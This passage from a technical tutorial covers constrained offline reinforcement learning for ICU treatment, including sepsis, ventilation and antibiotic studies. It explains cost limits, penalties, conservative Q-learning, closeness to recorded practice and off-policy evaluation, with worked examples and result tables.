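For any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the best policy is the same as with an ordinary penalty of w = λ. In practice, the difference is that people choose the limit d instead of the weight w. A hospital committee can discuss whether patients should average no more than two four-hour steps at a high dose, but it would struggle to discuss whether each such step should subtract 0.40 reward points from the total. If developers later rescale the reward, they would also have to choose a new weight, while a limit would keep its meaning.

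Sometimes no value of λ meets the limit exactly. Suppose the limit is an average of 2 high-dose steps, and the policy averages 2.5 with λ just below 0.42 and 1.5 with λ just above it. The mathematical solution is to use each version half the time. Few hospitals would want to allocate treatment at random, so developers would normally keep the stricter version, which averages 1.5.

### A cost limit for sepsis treatment

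Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) tested this method in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* by training sepsis policies on MIMIC-III. They assigned a cost of 1 to each step where the treatment broke rules based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, for example by giving a high vasopressor dose before enough fluid. They limited the average cost to 0.10 per step. They trained some policies on measurements alone and others on data that also included clinical notes and how often staff recorded new information.

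| | Steps that broke a rule | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Measurements only, no limit | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Measurements only, with limit | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Fuller picture, no limit | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Fuller picture, with limit | 5.3% | 0.662 |

The limit more than halved the violations and appeared to reduce the policy's value only slightly. Survival earns +1 and death −1, so a fall of 0.017 in estimated value is equivalent to less than one percentage point of survival, ignoring discounting. These are estimates from past records. Giving the policy more complete information also reduced violations, even without a limit.

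Training restrained both limited policies more than required, leaving their violation rates well below the permitted 10%. A policy closer to 10% might have kept more of the estimated value. The violation rate also combines different faults, including too much vasopressor too early and too much fluid too late. An auditor would therefore need the signed deviation for each drug to see whether the limit had made the policy too cautious with one of them.

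Developers also have to estimate the policy's average cost, because nobody has treated patients with it. If the true cost is higher than the estimate, a policy can appear to meet the limit but exceed it in a hospital. Yan and colleagues therefore train to a stricter limit than the one they want to meet. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the policy will satisfy the real limit with high probability if the gap between the two limits is at least as large as the possible errors.

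Yan and colleagues' own limits apply to the patient's condition instead of the dose. Oxygen saturation should stay at 92% or above, and urine output at 0.5 mL/kg per hour or more. A policy trained with these limits alone did not keep treatment moderate. On their measure of how much doses change over time, it scored 50.5 for vasopressors and 492 for fluids, compared with 4.34 and 6.48 for clinicians. A model can predict good oxygen saturation after doses that no clinician has ever given, and a limit on saturation will then allow those doses. When Yan and colleagues also restricted the policy to treatments and patient states like those in the records, its scores fell to 4.34 and 6.47.

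### What an average can hide

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost while treating a few patients very aggressively. Suppose the limit is one high-dose step per patient. If 95 of 100 patients have none and the other five have 18 each, the average is 0.9 and the policy meets the limit, even though those five patients spend all 72 hours on a high dose. If the cost is the same for any dose above 0.5 µg/kg/min, the average is also the same whether they received 0.6 or 2.0.

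A similar pattern appears in simulations. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) used a Lagrangian method to train sepsis policies and measured how much of the time lactate stayed below 4 mmol/L in 70 simulated patients. Under one policy, trained on a model of the whole population, the average was 89%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between patients.

That is close to the largest standard deviation possible with an average of 89%, about 31 points, which would occur if 11% of patients were always above the threshold and the rest never were. Most of the simulated patients must therefore have been below the threshold nearly all the time, while roughly one in ten was above it for most or all of the stay. When Wang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each patient, the average rose to 97%, so a different policy could have avoided much of the time above the threshold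 in the simulation.

A very strict average limit restricts how many patients are affected. If each violation counts as 1, the share of patients with any violation cannot exceed the average number per patient, so a limit of 0.05 guarantees that at most 5% of patients have one, provided the estimated average is right. The limit does not restrict how severe those violations are, which is a reason to keep a hard limit on the dose as well.

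Developers can also limit the average cost among the worst-affected 5% of patients, a measure called conditional value at risk. In the example with 100 patients, that average is 18, and the policy would fail. Separate limits for groups such as patients with heart failure would prevent low costs in one group from offsetting high costs in another, but each group needs enough patients to estimate its average cost reliably.

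### A ventilation policy with two penalties

Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, tested penalties on two ventilator settings at once. They used 10,739 ventilation events from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps and cut off after 72 hours. At each step, the policy chose among seven levels of tidal volume, four of PEEP and seven of FiO2.

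The reward at each step had three parts:

- The change in oxygen saturation, in percentage points, if saturation was below 95% both before and after the step. Otherwise this part was zero.
- A penalty of 0.375 for a tidal volume of 10 mL/kg or more.
- A penalty of 0.75 for an FiO2 of 0.6 or more.

Lee and colleagues chose the two weights by trying five values for each, from 0.1875 to 3. Because the policy chose among ranges of settings, they counted any range that contained a threshold as aggressive. The flagged ranges therefore began below the stated thresholds, at 9.12 mL/kg and an FiO2 of 0.55.

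Over a single step, high oxygen makes up for its penalty if it would raise saturation by at least 0.75 percentage points more than the best lower setting. For example, a patient at 88% might reach 90% on moderate oxygen, which scores 2. If high oxygen would bring her to 91%, it scores 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, and the policy should choose it. If it would bring her only to 90.5%, it scores 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75, and the policy should choose moderate oxygen.

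The calculation changes for a patient who needs high oxygen for a long time. The reward counts each rise in saturation once, but the penalty applies at every step. Six steps, or one day, of high oxygen cost

0.75 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁵) ≈ 4.4 points

and 18 steps cost about 12.4. Suppose that a patient's saturation would be 92% with continuous high oxygen and would drop to 80% at once without it. The difference of 12 points is less than the penalty for three days of high oxygen, so the patient would score better if left at 80% throughout. Rewarding the level of saturation at every step, instead of the change, would avoid this mismatch.

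The cut-off at 95% creates another problem. A rise from 88% to 94% earns 6 points, but a rise from 88% to 96% earns none. A fall from 96% to 90% carries no penalty, and the policy could then earn points by bringing the patient back up. The results do not suggest that the policies exploited this, since nearly all simulated patients ended at 95% or above, but developers should work through such cases before training.

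Lee and colleagues compared neural-network policies and decision trees with a model that imitated clinicians. They trained the neural networks with conservative Q-learning. A decision tree sorts patients through a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether saturation is below a certain level, and recommends the same settings for everyone in the same branch. The results come from simulated courses of treatment, in which each predicted change was a weighted average of what had happened to similar patients.

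| Policy | Steps with high tidal volume | Steps with high oxygen | Events ending below 95% saturation | Average change in saturation in those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | 24.19% | 25.57% | 1.90% | −0.47 |
| Neural network, no penalty | 15.63% | 37.68% | 1.01% | +0.04 |
| Neural network, with penalties | 0.76% | 11.75% | 0.13% | +0.63 |
| Tree with three levels, no penalty | 1.22% | 60.86% | 0.25% | −0.32 |
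| Tree with three levels, with penalties | 0% | 0% | 0.97% | −1.19 |
| Tree with five levels, no penalty | 0.86% | 99.25% | 0% | none |
| Tree with five levels, with penalties | 0% | 0% | 0.30% | −1.87 |

Without penalties, the neural network used high tidal volumes less often than the model that imitated clinicians, but used high oxygen more often. The five-level tree showed the same pattern more strongly, choosing high oxygen at 99.25% of steps and high tidal volume at less than 1%. A combined score would hide the neural network's shift, because it chose about 53 aggressive settings per 100 steps and the imitation model chose about 50.

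A policy can replace a penalized treatment with any treatment that has no penalty. PEEP had no penalty in this study, so a policy could raise it to make up for lower oxygen or tidal volume. An auditor should compare every setting before and after adding a penalty, including the settings without one.

### When restraint becomes undertreatment

Lee and colleagues point out that patients with severe respiratory failure may need the settings they penalise, so a policy should not avoid those settings entirely. Both penalised trees avoided them entirely. Trees are prone to this because each branch makes one recommendation for all its patients. For example, a branch might contain 100 patients, of whom ten would gain 3 percentage points of saturation from high oxygen and the rest nothing, an average gain of 0.3 points. Without a penalty, the tree gives high oxygen to all 100. With a penalty of 0.75,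 it gives it to none, not even the ten who need it. A neural network can avoid both errors if it can identify those ten patients.

Among events that ended with saturation below 95%, saturation fell by an average of 1.19 points under the three-level penalised tree and 1.87 under the five-level one. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a failure to help the patients who need aggressive treatment. That is plausible, but it is based on very few simulated events. Lee and colleagues kept 20% of the events, or about 2,150, for testing, so the two averages come from roughly 21 and 6 events, and the neural network's gain of 0.63 comes from about three.

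Each policy's average also covers a different group of patients. A policy that fails only in the hardest cases can have a worse average among its failures than one that fails more often. The five-level tree had fewer events ending below 95% than the three-level tree, yet its average was worse. Comparing the policies in the 13% of patients who started at or below 95% would be fairer, because that group is the same for every policy. Even then, small differences would be hard to trust, since the simulation's average error in predicting saturation one step ahead was 1.56 points.

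Rewarding a range with upper and lower limits is one way to guard against undertreatment. Yousuf and colleagues reward oxygen saturation between 88% and 96%, and carbon dioxide pressure in the blood between 28 and 55 mm Hg. A policy loses points if a patient gets too little oxygen or too much. The choice of measurements still matters, because three of the seven in their reward describe oxygen in the blood. These three make up half of the total weight, so one problem with oxygen can count three times.

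Another option is to penalise the harm that aggressive treatment can cause, rather than the setting itself. Yu and colleagues include driving pressure, the difference between peak airway pressure and PEEP, in their ventilation reward. High driving pressure is a sign that the ventilator may be injuring the lungs. They argue that a reward based only on deaths misses early lung injury, which can cause lasting problems in survivors.

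One-sided measures can also hide overtreatment. In a second simulation, of patients with acute low blood pressure, Wang and colleagues set a target range of 65 to 80 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure but counted all time at or above 65 as safe, so time spent far above the range would also count. Under one policy, the average pressure was 81 mm Hg.

### Limiting abrupt changes in dose

Penalties can also apply to changes in dose. The reduction in sudden vasopressor changes described in the previous section comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), which counted jumps of 0.786 µg/kg/min, the difference between no vasopressor and the highest level. According to the benchmark paper *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), any policy based only on the patient's current state may produce many such jumps.

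| | Clinicians | Learned policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one jump of 0.786 | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Steps with a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy eliminated most of the jumps but lost about three-quarters of the learned policy's estimated advantage over clinicians, though some of that advantage may not have been real. It also used vasopressors less often, so it may have avoided some jumps by withholding the drug instead of increasing it gradually. An auditor could check this by comparing doses in patients whose blood pressure stayed low.

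Jia and colleagues added the latest dose change to the patient's state and introduced the penalty at the same time, so the results do not show which one worked. The penalty was an extra term in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

λ₂ · max(|V| − 0.75, 0)

Here λ₂ is the weight, and V is the dose the policy recommends minus the dose at the previous step. When V is 0.786, the term equals 0.036 λ₂.

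As printed, this penalty term could hardly have influenced training, which adjusts a network in small steps that follow the slope of the loss. The policy uses an operation called argmax to recommend the dose with the highest Q-value, so a small adjustment usually changes neither the recommendation nor the penalty. For example, if the highest dose has a Q-value of 4.6 and the next-best dose has 3.9, lowering 4.6 to 4.59 leaves the penalty at 0.036 λ₂. The penalty's slope is zero except where two doses are tied for the highest Q-value, and there the penalty jumps.

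Unless the code used a different formula, the improvement probably came from the added information about dose changes, or from chance. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, changing only the random seed shifted vasopressor use by more than the 14-point difference here (38% versus 24%). Jumps fell by more, from 35% to 7.9%, but the study did not report how much that figure varies between seeds. A clearer test would train four versions, with neither change, each change alone, and both, using several seeds for each.

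There are two straightforward ways to build a penalty that works. Developers can subtract it from the reward at every recorded step with a large change in dose. The patient's state must then include the previous dose, because otherwise the same state and action could have different penalties. Alternatively, they can keep the penalty in the loss but replace the single recommended dose with a weighted average:

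average dose = Σ p(a) · dose(a), where p(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

The temperature, τ, controls how heavily the average weights the doses with the highest Q-values. Lowering the Q-value of the highest dose now lowers the average slightly, so the slope is no longer zero.

### Choosing the weight

Developers can choose a penalty weight by training policies with several weights and plotting each policy's benefit against its aggressiveness. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) does this for urinary tract infections, where doctors must prescribe an antibiotic before the laboratory results arrive. Broad-spectrum drugs are more likely to work, but overusing them makes bacteria more resistant.

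Their reward was

r = ω · 1[drug works] + (1 − ω) · 1[drug is not broad-spectrum]

With ω at 0.88, a broad-spectrum drug is worth choosing only if its chance of working exceeds the best alternative's by at least 0.12/0.88, or about 14 percentage points. The required advantage is larger when ω is lower. Boominathan and colleagues trained policies on specimens from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on 3,941 specimens from 2014 to 2016.

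| | Drug did not work | Broad-spectrum drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Policy that favours effectiveness | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Policy that favours restraint | 10.7% | 0.9% |

Both policies did better than doctors on both measures, so the choice is between the two policies. For every 1,000 patients, the more restrained policy would result in 18 more ineffective treatments but 295 fewer broad-spectrum prescriptions, or about 16 fewer prescriptions for each additional ineffective treatment. Doctors can debate whether this tradeoff is worthwhile without understanding ω.

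Boominathan and colleagues also tried a method that picks the most effective policy within a limit on broad-spectrum use. This method produced nearly the same set of trade-offs as the weighted rewards. Developers who train with cost limits can therefore draw the same kind of plot by varying the limit d instead of the weight.

In the antibiotic study, the laboratory had tested every specimen against all four drugs, so the researchers knew whether each drug would have worked. Sepsis and ventilation studies lack this information. For most treatments, developers can count how often a policy recommends aggressive treatment for recorded patients, but must estimate the benefit. The plot should show the uncertainty in those estimates and include clinicians for comparison. Each drug or setting needs its own plot, since a penalty on one may increase the use of another.

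It should also show the sickest patients separately. These imaginary results for an oxygen penalty show why:

| Weight | Steps with high oxygen | Time below 90% saturation, all patients | Time below 90% saturation, sickest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 2.0% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 2.1% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 2.3% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 3.6% | 24% |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.4 nearly halves the use of high oxygen and changes little else. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.5 reduces high-oxygen use by another 8 percentage points, but more than doubles the time that the sickest patients spend with low saturation. Across all patients, that time rises by only 1.3 percentage points, which would be easy to overlook. Clinicians might reasonably choose 0.4 or 0.75, depending on how harmful they consider the extra oxygen.

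Developers should then retrain the policy at the chosen weight with several seeds, and test it on patients whose records were not used to choose the weight. Lee and colleagues' penalised neural network chose high oxygen at 3.46% of steps when they were selecting their weights, but at 11.75% in their final results.

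## Keeping a policy close to what clinicians have done

Penalties and cost limits change the policy's objective, but they don't make its Q-values more accurate. Those estimates are least reliable for treatments that clinicians rarely gave, so many developers also keep the policy close to recorded practice. They can require a minimum number of recorded cases before the policy may recommend a treatment, penalise distance from the recorded dose, or lower the Q-values of treatments with little supporting data.

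### Why overestimates attract a policy

In a state where all 25 treatments are equally good, each might have 80% survival and a true Q-value of 60. With 64 cases per treatment, each estimated Q-value has a standard error of 10 points, and the highest of the 25 estimates will be about 80 on average, equivalent to 90% survival. The policy recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, which is about 20 points too high. Estimates from fewer cases have larger errors, so the highest one often belongs to a rarely used treatment.

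Training then carries the error backwards in time. Q-learning, a common way to learn Q-values, fits the value of each recorded action to a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is over every treatment available in that state. If the highest value at noon is 20 points too high, any treatment at eight that leads to that state gets a target almost 20 points too high. Choosing the highest value at eight then adds a new overestimate.

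Neural networks add another source of error, as Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The network learns only from recorded actions, but its training target also uses its own value estimates for actions that nobody took. A program that could experiment would try an overvalued action, get a poor result and lower the estimate. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) note in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* that offline learning has no such correction, so the records must already contain plenty of cases.

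### Minimum counts

The simplest remedy is to let the policy recommend a treatment only if enough similar patients received it. The AI Clinician requires five cases, so its recommendation based on six patients was allowed. A somewhat higher minimum would have excluded that recommendation, but the remaining estimates would still be imprecise. At 80% survival, the standard error is 18 percentage points with five cases, 13 with ten and 4 with a hundred. Distinguishing a two-point difference between treatments from chance would take about 3,200 patients per treatment.

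A high minimum also discards useful data. In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the AI Clinician's problem with 20,954 patients and removed every action that clinicians had taken fewer than 100 times in a state. The resulting policy had an estimated value of 11, compared with 66 for clinicians. Few of the 18,750 state-action combinations (750 states and 25 actions) reach 100 cases.

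Satija and colleagues instead kept the rare actions but subtracted 10 points for any that clinicians had taken fewer than ten times in that state. They also limited how far the policy could depart from clinicians' choices, with tighter limits where the estimates were less certain. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. A policy trained on survival alone recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those states, and the restrained policy did so in 93. The restrained policy therefore recommended vasopressors much less often, but about half of its recommendations were still for large doses (47 of 93, compared with 295 of 562).

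A policy can also follow clinicians' usual choices where data are scarce. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The policy could raise, lower or maintain each of four settings every hour. The researchers grouped the patients' conditions into 100 clusters and counted how often clinicians had made each choice in each cluster.

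Suppose clinicians left the oxygen flow unchanged in 80 of a cluster's 100 hours, lowered it in 17 and raised it in three. If the minimum count is five, raising the flow keeps its recorded probability of 3%, however high its Q-value. The other 97% goes to whichever of the two remaining choices has the higher Q-value. If no choice reaches the minimum, the policy follows the clinicians' frequencies.

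| | Estimated value | Hours in which the choice differed from clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | −0.18 | 68% |
| Minimum of 5 | −3.04 | 20% |
| Minimum of 10 | −3.56 | 11% |
| Minimum of 15 | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.32 | 6% |

With a minimum count of five, the policy scored 1.28 points higher than imitating clinicians. By comparison, a child's first abnormal assessment for brain injury subtracts 5 points. The unrestricted policy appears to do even better, but another model fitted to the same records estimated its value, and that model may also overestimate rare actions. The study had only 78 patients, with an average of 80 hours each. Because it counted hours, one child could supply all five, so counting patients would be safer.

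### A penalty for distance from the recorded dose

For a dose that can take any value, developers can penalise distance instead of counting cases. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added one term to an existing algorithm, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still teaches the method as a strong baseline. For one patient and one drug, training minimises

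−λ Q(s, π) + (π − a)²

where π is the recommended dose, a is the recorded dose, and λ is now the weight on the Q-value. The first part rewards a high estimated value, and the second penalises departure from the record.

If the estimated value rises with the dose at a constant slope g, then Q(s, π) is a constant plus gπ. The constant doesn't affect the best dose, which leaves

−λgπ + (π − a)²

The slope of this expression with respect to π is −λg + 2(π − a). Setting it to zero gives the minimum:

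π = a + λg/2

Suppose the recorded dose of norepinephrine is 0.10 µg/kg/min, and each additional 0.1 appears to be worth 2 points, so g is 20. With λ at 0.01, the policy recommends 0.20. Halving λ to 0.005 halves the departure from the recorded dose, and the recommendation falls to 0.15. If g were −20, the policy would recommend 0 with λ at 0.01 and 0.05 with λ at 0.005.

The weight λ therefore limits how far the policy departs from what clinicians have done, but g determines the direction. If confounding gives g the wrong sign, the policy moves in the wrong direction, though not very far. This is how the two sedation policies could both agree closely with clinicians yet tend in opposite directions.

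When doctors gave similar patients different doses, the formula also sets a to the average of those doses, which may be a dose that nobody gave and that a minimum count would exclude. The formula also raises the average dose where doctors gave no drug, because doses cannot go below zero and so errors in g do not cancel out as they would elsewhere.

The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies g, and therefore the departure, by 100. Fujimoto and Gu avoid this by dividing a fixed number, α, by the average size of the Q-values:

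λ = α / average |Q|

The method scales actions to run from −1 to 1 and sets α to 2.5. If the average Q-value is 60 and moving from the lowest dose to the highest appears to add 12 points, the slope g is 6 and the policy departs from the clinicians' dose by 0.125, or about 6% of the dose range. The value 2.5 was chosen for simulated robots, and values of 1 and 4 did worse on some of those tasks. Medical developers need to choose their own value and check the signed deviations it produces.

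### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning changes the Q-values instead of penalising the dose directly. In the version that Kumar and colleagues use for separate dose levels, training minimises

α · E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ · E[(Q(s, a_rec) − target)²]

where a_rec is the recorded action. The second part is ordinary Q-learning, which fits recorded actions to their targets. In the first part, the logarithm of the sum is a smooth version of the highest Q-value. The bracket is therefore roughly the gap between the highest Q-value and that of the treatment the patient received, and α controls how strongly training tries to close it.

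If the targets stay fixed and each state has its own Q-values, the minimum is at

new Q(a) = target(a) − α (μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

Here β(a) is the share of similar patients who received treatment a. The other share, μ(a), is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), computed from the new Q-values, so it is larger for treatments with higher Q-values. A treatment's Q-value falls if it is high but clinicians rarely gave the treatment.

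In this imaginary example, survival is worth +10 and death −10, and α is 0.1:

| Vasopressor dose | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5.70 | 6.00 | 5.80 | 6.60 |
| Share of patients who received it, β | 50% | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Weight, μ | 24.5% | 32.1% | 21.8% | 21.6% |
| Change, −0.1 × (μ/β − 1) | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.17 | −0.98 |
| New Q-value | 5.75 | 6.02 | 5.63 | 5.62 |

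Ordinary Q-learning would recommend the high dose. Because μ/β is 10.8 for that dose, its value falls by 0.98, and the policy recommends the low dose instead. The values of the two common choices hardly change. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the ordinary part of the loss as an anchor for the values of recorded actions.

The penalty depends on the share of patients, not their number, so it is the same for 2% of 10,000 patients (200 cases) as for 2% of 100 (two cases). A minimum count would distinguish them.

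Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, a version of this method will, with high probability, not overestimate the policy's average value. Individual Q-values can still be too high, as the small increases in the table suggest. The proof covers only errors from limited data, not confounding, which more records of the same kind would not correct.

### Diabetes treatment with and without the conservative term

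In a diabetes study, Nambiar and colleagues compared conservative Q-learning with an ordinary deep Q-network on 1.3 million clinic visits, training each policy three times. The third column shows how often treatment increased when HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was above the 7% target.

| | Matched doctors | Increased treatment above target | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.74 |
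| Ordinary Q-learning | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.06 |
| Conservative, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.65 |
| Conservative, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.53 |

The ordinary policy hardly ever agreed with doctors and was far more likely than they were to add new drugs. The conservative term removed most of that excess. At full strength, it made the policy slightly less likely than doctors to increase treatment, but when the term was weakened to α = 0.1, the policy was more likely than doctors to do so. Developers therefore also set how aggressive the policy will be when they choose α.

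Doctors left treatment unchanged at 64.0% of visits, so a policy that always recommended no change would have matched them more often than either conservative policy did. The conservative policies had better estimated values, but these estimates come from past records and varied considerably between training runs.

Nambiar and colleagues also trained conservative policies for sepsis, but had no ordinary policy to compare them with. The conservative policies matched clinicians only about 30% of the time. A method that discourages rare treatments can still disagree with clinicians often when clinicians use many different treatments.

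### Six ventilator settings at once

The number of possible treatments grows quickly when a policy controls several settings. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2022) applied conservative Q-learning to ventilators. Earlier systems handled two or three settings, according to *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*, the March 2026 version of the IntelliLung study. IntelliLung covers six: the control mode, breathing rate, tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP and FiO2. The mode is either volume control or pressure control, and the other five settings can vary continuously.

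Yousuf and colleagues divided the continuous settings into ranges, which gave 26,880 possible combinations. They removed all but the 1,870 that appeared in the records. This eliminates combinations that clinicians never use, such as a tidal volume and an oxygen level that are both far too low. But a combination that appears even once in any patient's record remains available for all patients, so one that is normal for one patient can still be chosen for another whom it might harm. Yousuf and colleagues therefore also used conservative Q-learning.

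They also calculated the Q-value of each combination as a sum of six parts, one per setting. Data on common combinations can then help estimate the value of a rare one that shares some of their settings. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) applies the same idea to sepsis, where the effects of high fluid doses were hard to estimate because there were fewer cases, from more varied patients. A simple sum cannot capture a danger that arises only when two settings are combined, so it is more important to remove such combinations beforehand.

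Yousuf and colleagues then adapted two methods to handle the control mode and the continuous settings together, without dividing them into ranges:

- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values only from treatments that clinicians gave. It then trains the policy to imitate those treatments, with more weight on the ones that did better than expected.
- EDAC trains several Q-networks and lowers the value of treatments on which they disagree. Disagreement is a sign that the records contain little evidence.

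Another network, trained to measure closeness, estimates how likely each pairing of patient and settings was in the records. A higher coverage score means the policy's recommendations look more like the pairings in the records.

| | Estimated value | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| Conservative Q-learning, settings in ranges | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

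The further a policy was from the records, the higher its estimated value. Yousuf and colleagues warn that these estimates can be too high when a policy departs far from the data, so the ranking may partly reflect overestimation. They consider the IQL policy the most likely to be acceptable to clinicians. They also used coverage to choose which version of each policy to keep. They selected the 10% of versions with the best coverage, then kept the one with the highest estimated value.

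Much of this difference would not show up in overall dose counts. The trained policies and clinicians chose similar overall mixes of tidal volumes, but the coverage scores for tidal volume alone were −11.77 for IQL and −167.77 for EDAC. A policy can use each volume as often as clinicians do but give it to different patients or combine it with different settings.

Converting a range back into an exact setting can also make a policy recommend settings that are rare in the records. When Yousuf and colleagues sorted the IQL policy's settings into ranges and replaced each with the most common value in its range, coverage fell from −0.38 to −35.99. Using the average value instead reduced it to −618.84. Clinicians may favour round numbers, so an average such as 43.7% oxygen could be rare in the records yet medically almost the same as 45%. A low coverage score is a reason to look more closely at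 a recommendation, but it does not show that the recommendation is dangerous.

### Copying old habits

A policy that stays close to the records can also reproduce their mistakes. In the diabetes data, doctors did not change treatment at 51.2% of visits where blood sugar was above target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that some of this may be clinical inertia, a failure to step up treatment because of short appointments or limited expertise. Their fully conservative policy increased treatment even less often than the doctors did. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may recommend unsafe settings if the records contain them.

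A policy can stay close to what clinicians have done without copying the average doctor. Where doctors treated similar patients differently, the records contain evidence about several options, and the policy can recommend the one that appears to work best. The method holds back only on treatments that can't be properly assessed from the records. A high estimated value for one of those treatments is a reason to test it in a trial rather than recommend it at the bedside.

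That reply is strong when the records are the only evidence. Nambiar and colleagues tried to overcome inertia by repeating records of rare treatments in the training data. In one version, they increased the share of the rarest treatment, which made up 0.01% of visits (about 130), by a factor of 776. Repeating those visits makes the conservative term treat them as common but adds no new evidence about the treatment.

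The reply is weaker when good evidence exists outside the records. Lung-protective ventilation, for example, has become more common since the MIMIC-III admissions, and a policy that stays close to those records will tend to preserve the older practice. Developers should use newer records or write the current recommendation into the rules and the reward.

### Statistical caution and clinical caution

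Keeping a policy close to recorded practice is statistically cautious because it avoids treatments whose effects are uncertain. Clinical caution, by contrast, means avoiding unnecessary harm to the patient from too much or too little treatment. Satija and colleagues' restrained policy used vasopressors less often, but clinicians usually gave none in 722 of the 750 states. The same method can lead to more treatment in patients whom clinicians usually treat intensively.

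The table for conservative Q-learning shows this if we reverse the order of the doses. Suppose that in severe shock, 50% of patients received the high dose, 40% the medium dose, 8% the low dose and 2% no drug. If giving no drug has the highest target, 6.60, the penalty lowers its value by 0.98, and the policy recommends the medium dose. That is probably sensible. But the penalty would be just as large if clinicians were routinely overtreating these patients and the 2% given no drug really did better.

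A policy can choose the wrong treatment even when data are plentiful. In the earlier example of confounding, both doses would meet a minimum of 100 cases, but the policy would still choose the wrong one. Liu and colleagues found the same bias towards too little treatment in sepsis policies. They addressed it by grouping patients more carefully, because stricter support rules would not have helped.

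### Combining closeness with penalties and hard limits

The methods protect against different errors:

| | What it restrains | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the records | Treatments with little data | Common mistakes, and intensive treatment where it is usual |
| Penalties and cost limits | Treatment that developers define as aggressive | A harmful substitute that carries no penalty |
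| Hard limits | Treatment that a rule forbids | Poor recommendations that no rule covers |

Policies learned offline need some constraint that keeps them close to what clinicians have done, even when developers also use penalties. A penalty lowers the value of one treatment, and the policy then switches to the alternative with the highest Q-value, which may be a treatment that clinicians rarely used and whose value is overestimated.

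Closeness can also weaken a penalty. Suppose that developers subtract w points for each µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The one-drug formula becomes

π = a + λ(g − w)/2

With λ at 0.01, g at 20 and w at 30, the recommendation is 0.05 below the recorded dose, or 0.75 for a patient on 0.80. If her mean arterial pressure has risen above 95 mm Hg, that still exceeds the limit of 0.65 that Festor and colleagues set for such patients. Raising w or λ could lower the dose, but would also change recommendations for everyone else. A hard limit enforced at run time would cap her dose at 0.65 directly.

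Sometimes the clinical rules forbid every treatment that appears often enough in the data. This could happen if a guideline has changed since the hospital collected its records, or if a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses. The software should then make no recommendation and tell the doctor why, because relaxing the minimum count would produce a recommendation with little evidence, and relaxing the clinical rule could produce a dangerous one.

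## Testing a constrained policy before clinical use

Constraints can keep a policy away from treatments that are forbidden, costly or rare in the records, but they don't show how patients would fare under it. Developers usually test that with off-policy evaluation, which uses past patients' outcomes to estimate what would have happened if the policy had chosen their treatment. The two most common methods are importance sampling, which gives extra weight to patients whose treatment matched the policy, and fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the policy's total reward.

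### How many patients still count

Importance sampling gives patient i the weight

wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the probability that the policy would choose the treatment the patient received at step t, β is the probability that clinicians would choose it for a similar patient, and Π multiplies the ratios for all the steps in the stay. The policy's estimated value is the average, across all patients, of each patient's weight times their total reward.

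Most treatment policies recommend a single action in each state, so π is 1 if the clinicians chose that action and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement during the stay reduces a patient's weight to zero. The remaining patients' weights also represent those excluded. If half of clinicians would choose the recommended treatment at the first step and a fifth would at the second, a patient who received both has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10.

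Suppose a hospital has 1,000 test patients. This table shows how many would match the policy throughout their stay, if agreement at each step were independent of the others:

| Agreement at each step | 5 steps | 13 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 590 | 254 | 150 |
| 80% | 328 | 55 | 18 |
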